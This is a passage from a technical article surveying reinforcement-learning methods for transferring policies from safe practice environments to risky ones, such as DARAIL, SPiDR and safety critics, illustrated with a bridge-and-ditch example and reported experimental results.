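Their method, DARAIL, treats DARC's practice runs as demonstrations of where the robot should go. It trains a second policy to produce the same sequences of states in the target, if necessary with different actions. A discriminator D learns to tell the demonstrated state changes from those of the new policy, and its output supplies an imitation reward, −log D. The new policy still trains mostly on practice data, with the ratio ρ = q/p accounting for the difference in dynamics. Its full reward is

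−log D + ρ(r + log D).

This reward equals the true reward r where the environments agree, because ρ is 1 there. If a practice transition is impossible in the target, ρ is 0 and only the imitation reward remains. Without the true reward, the ant that practiced with a disabled joint scored 3,239 instead of 5,357.

Guo and colleagues also tried changing gravity. In the table, gravity is 1.5 times as strong in the target environment as in the practice environment, and higher rewards are better.

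| Robot | DARC, in practice | DARC, in the target | DARAIL, in the target | Best in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| Walker2d | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
| Reacher | −17.2 | −55.3 | −9.5 | −8.3 |

The improvement is large for Walker2d, where DARC's policy had almost completely failed. But DARAIL's second policy needs good demonstrations, because it learns from DARC's runs in the training environment. With gravity at half its normal strength, DARC's ant earned only 348 in those runs. DARAIL then reached 990 in the target environment, compared with 2,058 for DARC itself.

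DARAIL takes one step in the target environment for every 100 in the practice environment, on top of the data DARC needs. Guo and colleagues found that DARC still did worse than DARAIL when given the same amount of target data. Their error bound no longer assumes that the best target policy does well in the practice environment, but it does require ρ to be bounded. ρ has no bound if a fall can happen in the target environment but never happens in the practice one. Imitation also wouldn't help on the bridge, because no choice of actions makes a failing bridge hold.

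### Filling in the missing transitions

In *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024) addressed cases where the support condition fails. They first bounded how much a policy's performance can differ between the two environments. When the condition holds, the bound depends on the divergence between their dynamics. When it fails, the bound gains a term for the value of states the agent can reach only in the target environment, which in the bridge example means the ditch.

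DADS changes the practice data in two ways before applying DARC's correction. It first samples practice transitions in proportion to (q/p)^(1/(1+μ)), so that the more realistic ones appear more often. The setting μ controls how far the data may move from the original. This step can't produce new transitions, because it only resamples those that occurred in practice.

The second step, MixUp, creates artificial transitions by averaging a practice transition with a target transition, including their states, actions and rewards. The averages can lie outside the range of the practice data. If either transition ends the episode, DADS uses the target transition unchanged, because averaging could leave the episode half-finished.

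MixUp's averaging makes sense when nearby numbers describe nearby physical states. A robot's leg can be halfway between two positions, but there is no state halfway between the goal and the ditch. MixUp also needs target transitions, so it could spread the effect of a fall to similar situations only after the agent had fallen.

The experiments suit the method in this respect. Le Pham Van and colleagues added random noise to the next state of four simulated robots, using ranges that only partly overlapped between the practice and target environments. They tested three amounts of overlap with five random seeds each. DARC's performance dropped sharply as the overlap shrank. DADS outperformed fine-tuning in nine of the twelve cases and beat an agent trained only on target data in six. On the Walker robot, removing MixUp hurt performance most when the overlap was medium or small.

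These experiments are good evidence that DADS can handle a practice environment whose disturbances cover the wrong range, but they don't include a rare hazard with a large penalty, which is a different problem.

### Why pooling safe and risky data is biased

Instead of changing the reward, the agent could pool its safe and risky records and learn one value function from them. Suppose it has 1,000 safe crossings, each worth 9, and adds risky crossings worth 5.4 on average. The pooled average drops below the detour's 8.1 only after more than 333 risky crossings, by which time the agent has fallen about 67 times. An agent that ignored the safe crossings would need only about 28 risky crossings. If the pooling agent kept adding 100 safe crossings for each risky one, its average would stay at about 8.96.

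Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the bias to the training targets in *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL*. Most value-based methods learn from targets of the form r + γV(s′). A target from the safe environment may be wrong because s′ came from p instead of q, and because V describes the future in the safe task. Both errors depend on V, which changes as the agent learns, so no fixed correction to each state and action can remove them.

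Their solution is to change both parts of the target. It becomes

r(s, a) + γ ( q(s′|s, a) / p(s′|s, a) ) Ṽ(s′),

where r is the reward in the safe task and Ṽ is the current estimate of the risky task's value. Averaging over safe transitions turns the weighted values into an average over q. The only remaining difference between the tasks is r̃ − r, the reward difference that also drives the correction when the dynamics stay fixed.

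Learning then has two stages. First, the agent fits a baseline to the reweighted safe data. Second, it subtracts the baseline from targets collected in the risky environment and fits another function, the correction, to what is left. Its estimate for the risky task is the sum of the baseline and the correction. The baseline can be complicated because safe data is plentiful, but the correction has to be simple enough to learn from little data.

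If the practice bridge fails 1% of the time, reweighting gives the right answer. When the bridge holds, the weight is 0.8/0.99 and the weighted target is 7.27. When it fails, the weight is 20 and the weighted target is −180. The average is 0.99 × 7.27 − 0.01 × 180 = 5.4, whereas DARC gave 8.64 from the same information. But the reweighted estimate is noisy. In 100 practice crossings, there is a 37% chance that the bridge never fails, and the estimate is then 7.27.

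Reweighting also needs the support condition. On the original safe bridge, every crossing reaches the goal and has a weight of 0.8, so the baseline is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. The agent in the coverage example that knew the failure rate but counted the ditch as zero computed the same value. The second stage could learn the missing −1.8, but only from risky crossings. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't make the results of those crossings any less noisy, so learning the correction for this one bridge takes as many crossings as learning its value from scratch. The agent saves data only if what it learns on one bridge also applies to others.

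### What the alignment theorem promises

Chen and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total value that the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best policy. Their Theorem 4.6 bounds it, up to constants and logarithms, by the sum of two terms:

H √( N^β₁ (N^(β₁+1) + N^(α₁+1)) ) + H √(CN) N^(α₀/(2(α₀+1))) κ^(−1/(2(α₀+1))).

Here H is the length of an episode, and β₁ and α₁ describe the complexity of the correction. C measures how well the safe data covers the states and actions, α₀ governs the error in the baseline, and κ is the number of safe samples for each risky one. (This κ has nothing to do with the corrective reward, and β₁ is not an inverse temperature.)

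The first term is the regret from learning in the risky environment. This term grows as N^(1/2+β₁) when α₁ is no larger than β₁. Without transfer, regret grows as N^(1/2+β₀), where β₀ describes the complexity of the whole task. The simplified rate printed in the paper has β₀ in both places, but the theorem gives β₁. If β₀ were 0.25 and β₁ were 0.05, the two rates would differ by a factor of about 6 after 10,000 episodes.

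More safe data reduces the second term, sometimes slowly. With α₀ = 1, halving it takes 16 times as much safe data.

The theorem also assumes that the total error in the estimated ratios shrinks as κ grows. This is plausible when someone knows the ratios or can work them out from a trusted description, but not when the agent has to learn any of them by trial. For example, if the agent has made only ten risky crossings, the failure rate remains uncertain no matter how many safe crossings it has made.

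The experiments don't test this assumption because they vary only the reward. Chen and colleagues gave every state and action in a grid a random reward, then added noise to those rewards to create the source task. They compared their method with pooling and with learning from the target alone, using tables and neural networks. Their method learned fastest throughout, and pooling was often worse than learning from the target alone.

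With identical dynamics, every ratio is 1, so the reweighting has no effect. The reward noise is also independent for each state and action, which makes the correction small but not simpler than the reward in the sense the theory requires. The results support learning a baseline and a correction separately, but they don't test the reweighting, which is the part that matters when the dynamics change.

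### Learning only what differs

If the safe and risky environments differ in only a few transitions, the agent can transfer a model of the dynamics and correct those transitions. Chai, Chen and Yang (2025), in *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes*, describe the dynamics by a large matrix with two parts. The low-rank part, which a few underlying patterns can generate, is the same in both environments. The sparse part, which has few nonzero entries, differs between them in at most e entries.

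The algorithm estimates both parts from N₀ episodes in the source environment. In the target environment, it searches only for a difference with at most e entries and updates it after each episode. It chooses actions optimistically, using the highest value that the remaining uncertainty allows.

After N₀ source episodes, the regret over N target episodes is at most the sum of two terms. One is proportional to N/√N₀ and comes from errors left over from the source. The other is proportional to √(eN) and comes from learning how the target differs. If N₀ is around N², the bound is about √(eH⁵N), ignoring logarithms, and no longer depends on the size of the full matrix. For 100 risky episodes, that would be about 10,000 safe ones, though fewer are enough when the shared structure is simple.

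In a table of probabilities, the safe and risky bridges differ in only two entries, the chances of reaching the goal and the ditch, so e is 2 and would stay 2 if the map had thousands of other roads. The method of Chai and colleagues also doesn't need the support condition, because it corrects the safe estimate by adding to it instead of multiplying it. It can therefore give the ditch a probability of 0.2 even though the safe estimate is zero.

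The agent still has to discover the difference by trial, and because it explores optimistically, it will try the bridge until it has enough evidence to rule it out. The analysis also assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so it must be told in advance how bad the ditch is. These results are theoretical, and we don't yet know how often real environments differ in so few entries.

### How many risky episodes are unavoidable

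*A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound, which is how much data from the risky target environment is enough for a particular algorithm, and a lower bound, which is how much any algorithm needs. The agent has a fixed set of records from a source environment and can also act in the target. Both environments have the same rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but their dynamics may differ in any way. The agent is given a limit ν(s, a) on the L1 distance between their transition probabilities for each state s and action a.

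While learning, the agent computes two optimistic values for each action and keeps the smaller. One uses only target data, and the other uses all the data plus an allowance for the shift, which grows with ν and with the share of source records. Both are above the true value with high probability, so the source records can tighten the estimate without making it too low. LRMax, the method for a series of tasks, chose between upper bounds in the same way. To pick a final policy, the agent instead computes two pessimistic values and keeps the larger.

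Suppose the final policy has to be within ε of the best. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of target episodes that is enough for their algorithm is

A [ H³S/(εΔ) − (N/C)(1 − H²ν/Δ)₊ ]₊,

and, when C is at least A, every algorithm can fail on some pair of environments if it has fewer than

A [ HS/(εΔ) − (N/C)(1 − ν/Δ)₊ ].

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the episode length, and N is the number of full-episode source records. Δ is the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one, and ν is now the largest shift anywhere. C compares how often the best target policy visits each state and action with how often the records do. The subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero.

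The subtracted terms show how much source data reduces the number of target episodes needed. With no shift, each source record reduces that number by up to A/C. The reduction shrinks as ν grows, reaching zero at ν = Δ in the lower bound and sooner, at ν = Δ/H², for the algorithm. The leading terms also differ by a factor of H², which is 400 for 20-step episodes, so the true requirement could lie within a wide range.

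In the bridge example, the safe records don't reduce the amount of risky data needed, because which route is better depends entirely on the shift. Without discounting, as in this setting, the detour is worth 10 and the risky bridge 6. Rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks this gap from 4 to 0.2, which is less than the ν of 0.4. Better coverage wouldn't help, since records of a random policy take the detour half the time and C is already only 2. A less dangerous bridge wouldn't help either, because halving the failure rate halves both the gap and ν.

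Safe data can still help elsewhere on a larger map. Wu and colleagues' finer bound on regret calculates the benefit of safe data separately for each state and action, so the records of solid roads remain useful even when one bridge is unreliable.

The agent needs to know ν in advance. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result for one-step problems showing that, without some knowledge of the shift, no method that uses biased records can be guaranteed to beat one that ignores them. They also give a version that tries several guesses at the shift as it learns. It has lower regret than pure online learning when the shift is very small, but a worse guarantee when the shift is large. For safe training, someone therefore has to estimate how much the real environment differs from the training environment before the agent has explored it.

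The tests used a grid of 16 states with 20-step episodes. The agent moved in its chosen direction 95% of the time in the target and 75%, 45% or 25% of the time in the source. The proposed algorithm for learning online had lower regret than pure online learning at every level of shift. Methods that used source data without a comparison or an allowance for bias could do worse than methods with no source data, and one of them degraded significantly with 1,000 source records. Records from a policy that was optimal in the target were more useful than those from a random policy.

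These experiments scaled down the allowances for uncertainty to a setting of 0.01, so they tested a less cautious algorithm than the one in the theory. The agent also slipped more often in the source environment than in the target, which is the reverse of safe training, so the source data included every kind of slip it could meet later.

### Using a crude simulator to reduce noise

Multi-fidelity methods combine a few accurate trials that are hard to run with many easier, less accurate ones. The less accurate trials can help even when their average is wrong, if their errors follow a pattern the agent can measure.

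Suppose the real bridge fails only in high wind. It is windy on 25% of days, and the bridge fails on 80% of those, which gives the usual failure rate of 20%. A crude simulator drops the bridge on every windy day, so its failure rate is 25%. The agent makes some real crossings, runs the simulator for the same days, and also runs it for thousands of other days to find its long-run average. It then estimates the real failure rate as

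(real failures per crossing) − 0.8 × (simulated failures on those days − 0.25).

If the real crossings happened on unusually windy days, the second term adjusts for that. The estimate has no systematic error, and its variance is a quarter of what it would be without the simulator, so the agent would need about 7 real crossings instead of 28 and would expect one or two falls instead of five or six.

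The agent also needs a source for the factor of 0.8, such as earlier trials, although a poor choice only makes the estimate noisier. Simulating the safe bridge doesn't reduce the number of real crossings needed. That bridge holds on every simulated day, windy or calm, so its results are unrelated to the real failures and the agent again needs 28 crossings.

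## Does a policy trained in a safe environment stay safe in a risky one?

An agent can take a dangerous action even when its values correctly account for the risk. Suppose the real bridge fails on 4% of crossings. Crossing is then worth 0.9 × (0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 10) = 8.28, slightly more than the detour's 8.1, so an agent that maximizes reward crosses every time. It ends up in the ditch on 4% of trips, but its owner might accept only 1%.

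A designer therefore has to ask separately whether a transferred policy earns a high reward and whether it avoids harm. Its safety can also change over time, because an agent may cause accidents while it is still learning in the real environment, or only after training ends.

### Giving harm its own budget

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm apart from reward. Each state and action has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent must

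maximize E[ Σ γ^t r ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t c ] ≤ budget.

In the bridge example, let the cost be 1 in the ditch and 0 everywhere else. With a 4% failure rate, crossing has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. A limit of one fall in 100 trips gives a budget of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The best policy within that budget crosses on a quarter of its trips and takes the detour on the rest.

Many solvers enforce the budget by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. They raise the weight when the policy is over budget and lower it when the policy is under. Here the right weight is 5, which makes the ditch worth −15 instead of −10 and the bridge exactly as good as the detour. At any lower weight, the agent would cross every time.

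The penalty for falling that the solver sets in the safe environment does not transfer to the real bridge. The agent never falls in the safe environment under any policy, so the solver lowers the penalty to zero and the agent learns to cross on every trip. On the real bridge, it then falls four times as often as the limit allows.

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a constraint holds when the simulator includes the hazard. The team trained a policy in simulation to fly a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) around four cylindrical obstacles to a target. Across 10,240 test flights, they compared fixed penalties for coming too close to an obstacle with a penalty that the solver adjusted during training.

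| Price | Flights with a collision | Flights that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 99.2% | 100% |
| Fixed at 16 | 8.7% | 67.9% |
| Fixed at 32 | 0.3% | 19.4% |
| Adjusted during training | 0.4% | 100% |

The adjusted penalty started at 8 and settled at 2.29. That is below the fixed penalty of 4, which led to collisions on nearly every flight, so the penalty's earlier values during training seem to matter as well as its final value.

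Their constraint also differs from the standard one by limiting a smoothed maximum of the danger over the flight instead of the total. A limit on the total can allow one very bad moment if the rest of the flight is safe. Given one flight with a collision and one without, the smoothed maximum is higher for the flight with the collision 99.8% of the time, compared with only 70% for the total.

Tan and colleagues then moved the policy, without retraining, to a more realistic simulator with its own flight controller. Over 100 flights, the deepest incursion into an obstacle averaged 18.8 millimeters, up from 0.1, and the worst was 97.1 millimeters. The cost of tracking the desired velocity rose by only 13%. The policy's danger score was already above the training limit of 0.35 in the original simulator, at 0.67, and rose to 0.86 in the new one.

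The policy flew about ten of the same test cases, a tenth of the total, on a physical drone with no incursions. Ten clean flights would be unsurprising even if the policy had an incursion on one flight in ten on average. In a second physical test, the drone flew a continuous 12-leg course through a cluttered area. It reached every goal but intruded into an obstacle by up to 8 centimeters on one leg. These measurements use the drone's center of mass, so a propeller could touch an obstacle on a flight that counts as clean.

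The researchers suggest training with slightly enlarged obstacles to compensate for such errors. A margin of 10 centimeters would have covered every incursion in these transfer tests. This approach relies on the policy receiving each obstacle's position and radius, so it would not help with an obstacle missing from that list.

Another of their tests shows that a policy can still earn reward while becoming less safe. With eight obstacles instead of four, and less space between them, the policy still reached its goal on 99% of flights. But while 95% of flights had previously kept more than 1.8 centimeters of clearance, the worst 5% now had incursions of at least 19.2 centimeters.

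### Why averaging over simulators is not enough

Engineers usually train a single policy across many copies of a simulator with randomly chosen settings, such as friction, mass or motor strength. This method is called domain randomization. They hope that a policy that works in all the copies will also work in the real world. The natural way to add a safety constraint is to keep the average cost across the copies within the budget.

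A policy can meet a safety limit on average across simulators but exceed it in the simulator that resembles reality. If the bridge never fails in half of the simulators and fails 2% of the time in the other half, a policy that always crosses falls on 1% of trips on average, which is within the owner's limit. If the real bridge is like the second half, the policy falls on 2% of trips, twice the limit.

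The simulators may also all be wrong in the same direction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two actions and a state that is both rewarding and costly. With one choice of numbers, the riskier action leads to that state 55% of the time in every simulator and the safer action 50% of the time. In reality the figures are 60% and 55%. If the budget allows exactly 55%, training selects the riskier action, which is within budget in every simulator but over budget in reality. This can happen however small the gap between simulation and reality is, if the budget is tight enough.

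Wider randomization does not reliably help. In a simulated race car task, the researchers extended the range of the car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still broke its safety constraint in the test environment.

### Adding the mismatch to the cost

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", starts from a bound on the real cost of a policy. In the notation used here, it is

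real cost ≤ average simulated cost + E[ Σ γ^t × γ L W(s, a) ],

where the sum follows the paths that the policy takes in simulation. W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. Unlike the total variation distance, it also counts how far the probability has to move. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

In the bridge example, if the goal and the ditch are one unit apart and the real bridge again fails 20% of the time, the real dynamics move 0.2 of the probability by one unit, so W is 0.2. L is 1 because the future cost is 0 at the goal and 1 in the ditch. Crossing has zero cost in the safe environment. The second term is 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.18, which equals the real cost of crossing.

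If the designer adds a penalty of at least γLW to the simulated cost of every action, the simulated cost of any policy is at least its real cost. A policy that stays within the budget in simulation therefore also stays within it in reality. SPiDR's guarantee rests entirely on this argument and needs no trials in the real environment. It requires that some policy can stay within the budget even with the penalty added. If none can, the SPiDR paper says the designer must improve the simulator or let the agent learn cautiously online.

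The designer cannot calculate this penalty, because W depends on the real dynamics. SPiDR replaces it with a measure of how much the simulators' predictions differ. At each step, several randomized simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm computes the variance of each component of the state across these predictions, sums the variances, multiplies the sum by a weight, and adds the result to the cost. The rest of the training stays the same, so the method works with most existing solvers.

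A theorem connects the two quantities. With high probability, the largest mismatch is at most a constant times the disagreement, plus a term for how far reality lies from the average simulator, plus terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows. The theorem assumes that

- the real dynamics are close to those of the average simulator, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,
- no single simulator is far from that average either,
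- the set of possible states is bounded, and
- the predicted next states are spread out by some minimum amount everywhere.

The original bound also requires the future cost to change smoothly from state to state, which can be a strong assumption. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* that in driving, a small change in the controls can separate a safe pass from a collision.

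### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

The SPiDR team trained policies for two physical robots entirely in simulation. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, with harder crashes counting more heavily against it. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands without bending any joint into the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other. The team ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1.

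SPiDR met the safety constraint on both robots. Policies from ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on the real robots. SPiDR's cautious policies also got more reward on the car, because the ordinary policies drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods performed about equally well.

RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe learning, followed the commands in 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison gave SPiDR an advantage because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings. The Go1 result also held when the researchers switched to a different learning algorithm.

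They also tried the simpler remedy of training the car with a smaller budget to leave a margin for error. This reduced the real cost, but not enough, even with a training budget of zero. A smaller budget has the same effect as a penalty that is equal everywhere, whereas SPiDR concentrates its penalty where the predictions differ, such as when a pole is nearly upright and a small push could tip it either way.

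The researchers compared the methods on six simulated benchmark tasks with different training and test environments. SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six, while ordinary domain randomization exceeded it on all of them. In the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of simulators per prediction, eight were enough. The penalty added little training time. A version that learned from camera images took about 33 minutes to train with it and 30 without it.

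The weight on the penalty is harder to choose than it may seem from these results. For the real robot, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large weight and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the car they tried weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 gave both safety and good performance. If the initial weight is large enough, the first real trial is safe and the later ones only improve performance. But the theorem doesn't specify how large that is, and the designer has to judge it from experience with the simulator.

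However, this caution also makes the agent avoid places that are safe but uncertain. If the real bridge never fails but half of the simulators drop the agent into the ditch, a large penalty makes the agent take the detour every time. It loses 0.9 per trip and never collects evidence that the bridge is sound, because it never crosses.

### Hazards that every simulator leaves out

A variance penalty does not account for a hazard that every simulator omits. If the bridge holds in all of them, their predictions are identical, so the variance and the penalty are zero, whatever the penalty's weight. The table shows the weight needed to raise the simulated loss from crossing to its real value of 0.18, for different average failure rates in the simulators.

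| Average simulated failure rate | Simulated cost of crossing | Disagreement | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | No weight is enough |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.0099 | 17 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.0475 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

The theorem does not cover the top row, because the average simulator there fails the support condition and so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from reality is infinite. The top row also violates the assumption of a minimum spread. The researchers consider that assumption mild because real machines have sensor noise and other randomness. But noise that affects the bridge and the detour equally would add the same penalty to both, so the penalty would not reflect the danger of the ditch.

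Even so, SPiDR can sometimes protect against effects that its training simulators leave out. In the simulated race car task, the training simulators ignored the forces between the tires and the ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the constraint, probably because the training simulators' predictions differed most for fast, sharp maneuvers, where tire forces also matter. In each of the other five benchmark tasks, the test also changed at least one setting, such as the length of a pole, that had stayed fixed in training.

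Disagreement about one thing can alert the agent to a separate danger if both occur in the same situations. It would not alert the agent to a rotten plank on an otherwise ordinary bridge, because nothing else about the bridge would cause disagreement.

### Screening actions with a safety critic

The designer can transfer what the agent has learned about danger instead of making a policy cautious. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) does this with a safety critic, a function that estimates the chance of a future failure after each action. The agent learns the critic in an environment where failures are tolerable, then uses it to screen actions while learning a harder task.

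The critic satisfies a Bellman equation of its own. Its value is 1 in a failed state, and otherwise

Q_safe(s, a) = γ_safe E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

where γ_safe is a discount factor. With γ_safe = 0.9, an agent that practices on a bridge that fails 20% of the time learns a risk of 0.18 for crossing. In the harder task, the agent discards any action whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every action it considers is too risky, it takes the least risky one.

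An early, clumsy policy may fall soon after a sensible action, so a critic trained on that policy can judge the action dangerous. The researchers therefore trained the critic on policies whose actions it was already screening. During practice, the agent also favored actions just under the risk threshold, where the critic most needed data.

The method was tested in three simulated tasks. In one, a four-legged robot practiced walking at 0.3 meters per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. While learning, it fell in about 5% of attempts with the critic and roughly three times as often without it. In another, a navigation task much like the bridge example, the agent could take a narrow path between two lava pits or a longer route around them. It fell 1% of the time while learning. It went around the pits with a risk threshold of 0.05 and between them with a threshold of 0.2.

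The third task was to turn a cube with a robot hand. The screened agent dropped the cube less often than any other, but an unscreened agent learned to turn it better. The critic was too cautious for the harder task.

The method also has a guarantee, which holds if the critic is accurate and its practice data cover every state and action that the agent meets later. Practice on the safe bridge violates the second condition because the agent never sees the ditch, so the critic learns a risk of zero for crossing. A similar problem arises if the failure rate changes. A critic trained on a bridge with a 1% failure rate would put the risk at 0.009 and keep allowing the agent to cross a bridge that fails 20% of the time. The published algorithm does not update the critic during the harder task, so the falls would not correct its estimate.

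Later methods listed by As and colleagues added safeguards around the critic. One from 2020 uses deliberately conservative estimates of risk, which help when the critic is slightly wrong. Another, from 2021, hands control to a separate recovery policy, which helps when there is still time to recover.

### Carrying constraints to new tasks

When the environment stays the same and only the goals and safety rules change, an agent can check its old policies against the new rules without learning again. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the agent successor features for costs as well as rewards, so it can quickly calculate the reward and cost each old policy would have in the new task.

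Generalized policy improvement chooses the old policy and action with the highest reward, so it doesn't account for the budget. Feng and colleagues therefore subtract the cost multiplied by a weight, which they estimate from the old policies alone. In the example with a 4% failure rate, the agent would compare 8.28 minus 0.036 times the weight for crossing with 8.1 for the detour. The budget requires a weight of 5, but with a weight of 0 or 1 the agent would cross every time.

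The method generally had the fewest failures in three simulated settings: a grid of rooms, a two-jointed arm and a navigating robot. Estimating the penalty weight also led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. The agents still failed sometimes while learning, because they had to explore. The method works only with a finite set of actions, and its error bound grows with the difference between the old and new tasks. It also requires the dynamics to stay the same, because totals learned on the safe bridge would put the risk of crossing at zero under any new rule.

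A safe policy trained before anyone has chosen the agent's task can also be transferred. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) first trained a guide in a controlled environment. The guide received the safety costs but no goal. It also received a small reward for moving around, so that it would explore. A second policy, the student, then learned the real task.

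The guide serves as a prior policy for the student, which is penalized for departing from the guide's behavior. This penalty weakens as the student becomes safer. The guide can also take control. In the more successful version, the student acts until it incurs its first cost, and then the guide finishes the episode.

Yang and colleagues tested this in three simulated navigation tasks, running each experiment ten times. Their agent kept its average cost within the budget throughout training. The only other method that did so used an expert that already knew the target task. A pre-trained safe policy became unsafe as it adapted to the new reward. A student that acted without the guide's help also exceeded the budget early in training.

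They prove that any policy that is safe in the controlled environment is safe in the real one, provided that the same behavior has the same expected cost in both. That condition assumes the two environments are equally risky, which is not true of the bridge, where crossing has a cost of 0 in one and 0.18 in the other. The researchers acknowledge that a change in costs or in the situations the agent meets could make the guide's knowledge useless. Handing over control after the first cost also suits minor bumps better than serious accidents, because the guide can't help if that first cost comes from a fall into the ditch.

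### Making the risky environment safer to learn in

If the agent has to encounter hazards in the real environment, the designer can still make those encounters less harmful. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) noted in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* that training a robot at a secluded site can be misleading, because a robot that will work among people may not have been tested around them.

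In one proposed method, a robot arm starts work in a new place with a low limit on its torque, the turning force of its joints. If the damage from an accident is proportional to that limit, the expected damage is at most the chance of an unsafe event times the limit. After each round of trials, the algorithm estimates how high that chance could become in the next round and sets the limit so that the product equals the acceptable damage. If the estimated chance falls from 50% to 10%, the robot may use five times as much torque.

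With this approach, accidents still happen, but they are small. In the bridge example, this would mean sending a light, cheap robot across first. The approach doesn't help if even the mildest version of the accident is unacceptable.

Turchetta and colleagues instead use an automatic teacher that steps in before an accident. Each type of rescue is triggered by a set of states and returns the student to a safe place. The teacher does not need to be able to do the task itself. It learns which rescues to use, and in what order, by observing a series of students.

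In a simulated moon landing, the teacher had a narrow set of limits that kept the student close to the landing pad and a wide set that gave it more room. The best curriculum used the narrow limits first. The table gives averages over ten students for each method.

| Training | Failures during training | Successful landings afterwards | Failed landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
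| Narrow limits only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide limits only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The curriculum nearly eliminated failures during training, but its students failed slightly more often afterwards than students who had trained without a teacher. Training under the narrow limits alone was the safest but produced the most dangerous policy, because a student that never leaves a small region does not learn what to do outside it.

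Forgiving rescues caused a related problem in a second task, crossing a slippery frozen lake, where some rescues returned the student to its previous position. Students rescued this way learned about the goal quickly but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way the real lake would not allow. The best curriculum started with these rescues and later switched to sending the student back to the start.

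Training is guaranteed to be safe only if no single step can take the student from outside the trigger states into danger. On the bridge, one step from A can end in the ditch, so A would have to be a trigger state, and the student would never get to choose a route. The teacher could allow the crossing only if it could catch the student during the fall, for example with a net.

The agent would learn more from a net than from the safe bridge. It would fall into the net at the real failure rate, and because the teacher limits how many times the agent may be rescued, each fall would count against crossing. The agent could then learn to avoid the bridge without ever reaching the ditch, though the designer would still have to choose the limit on falls.
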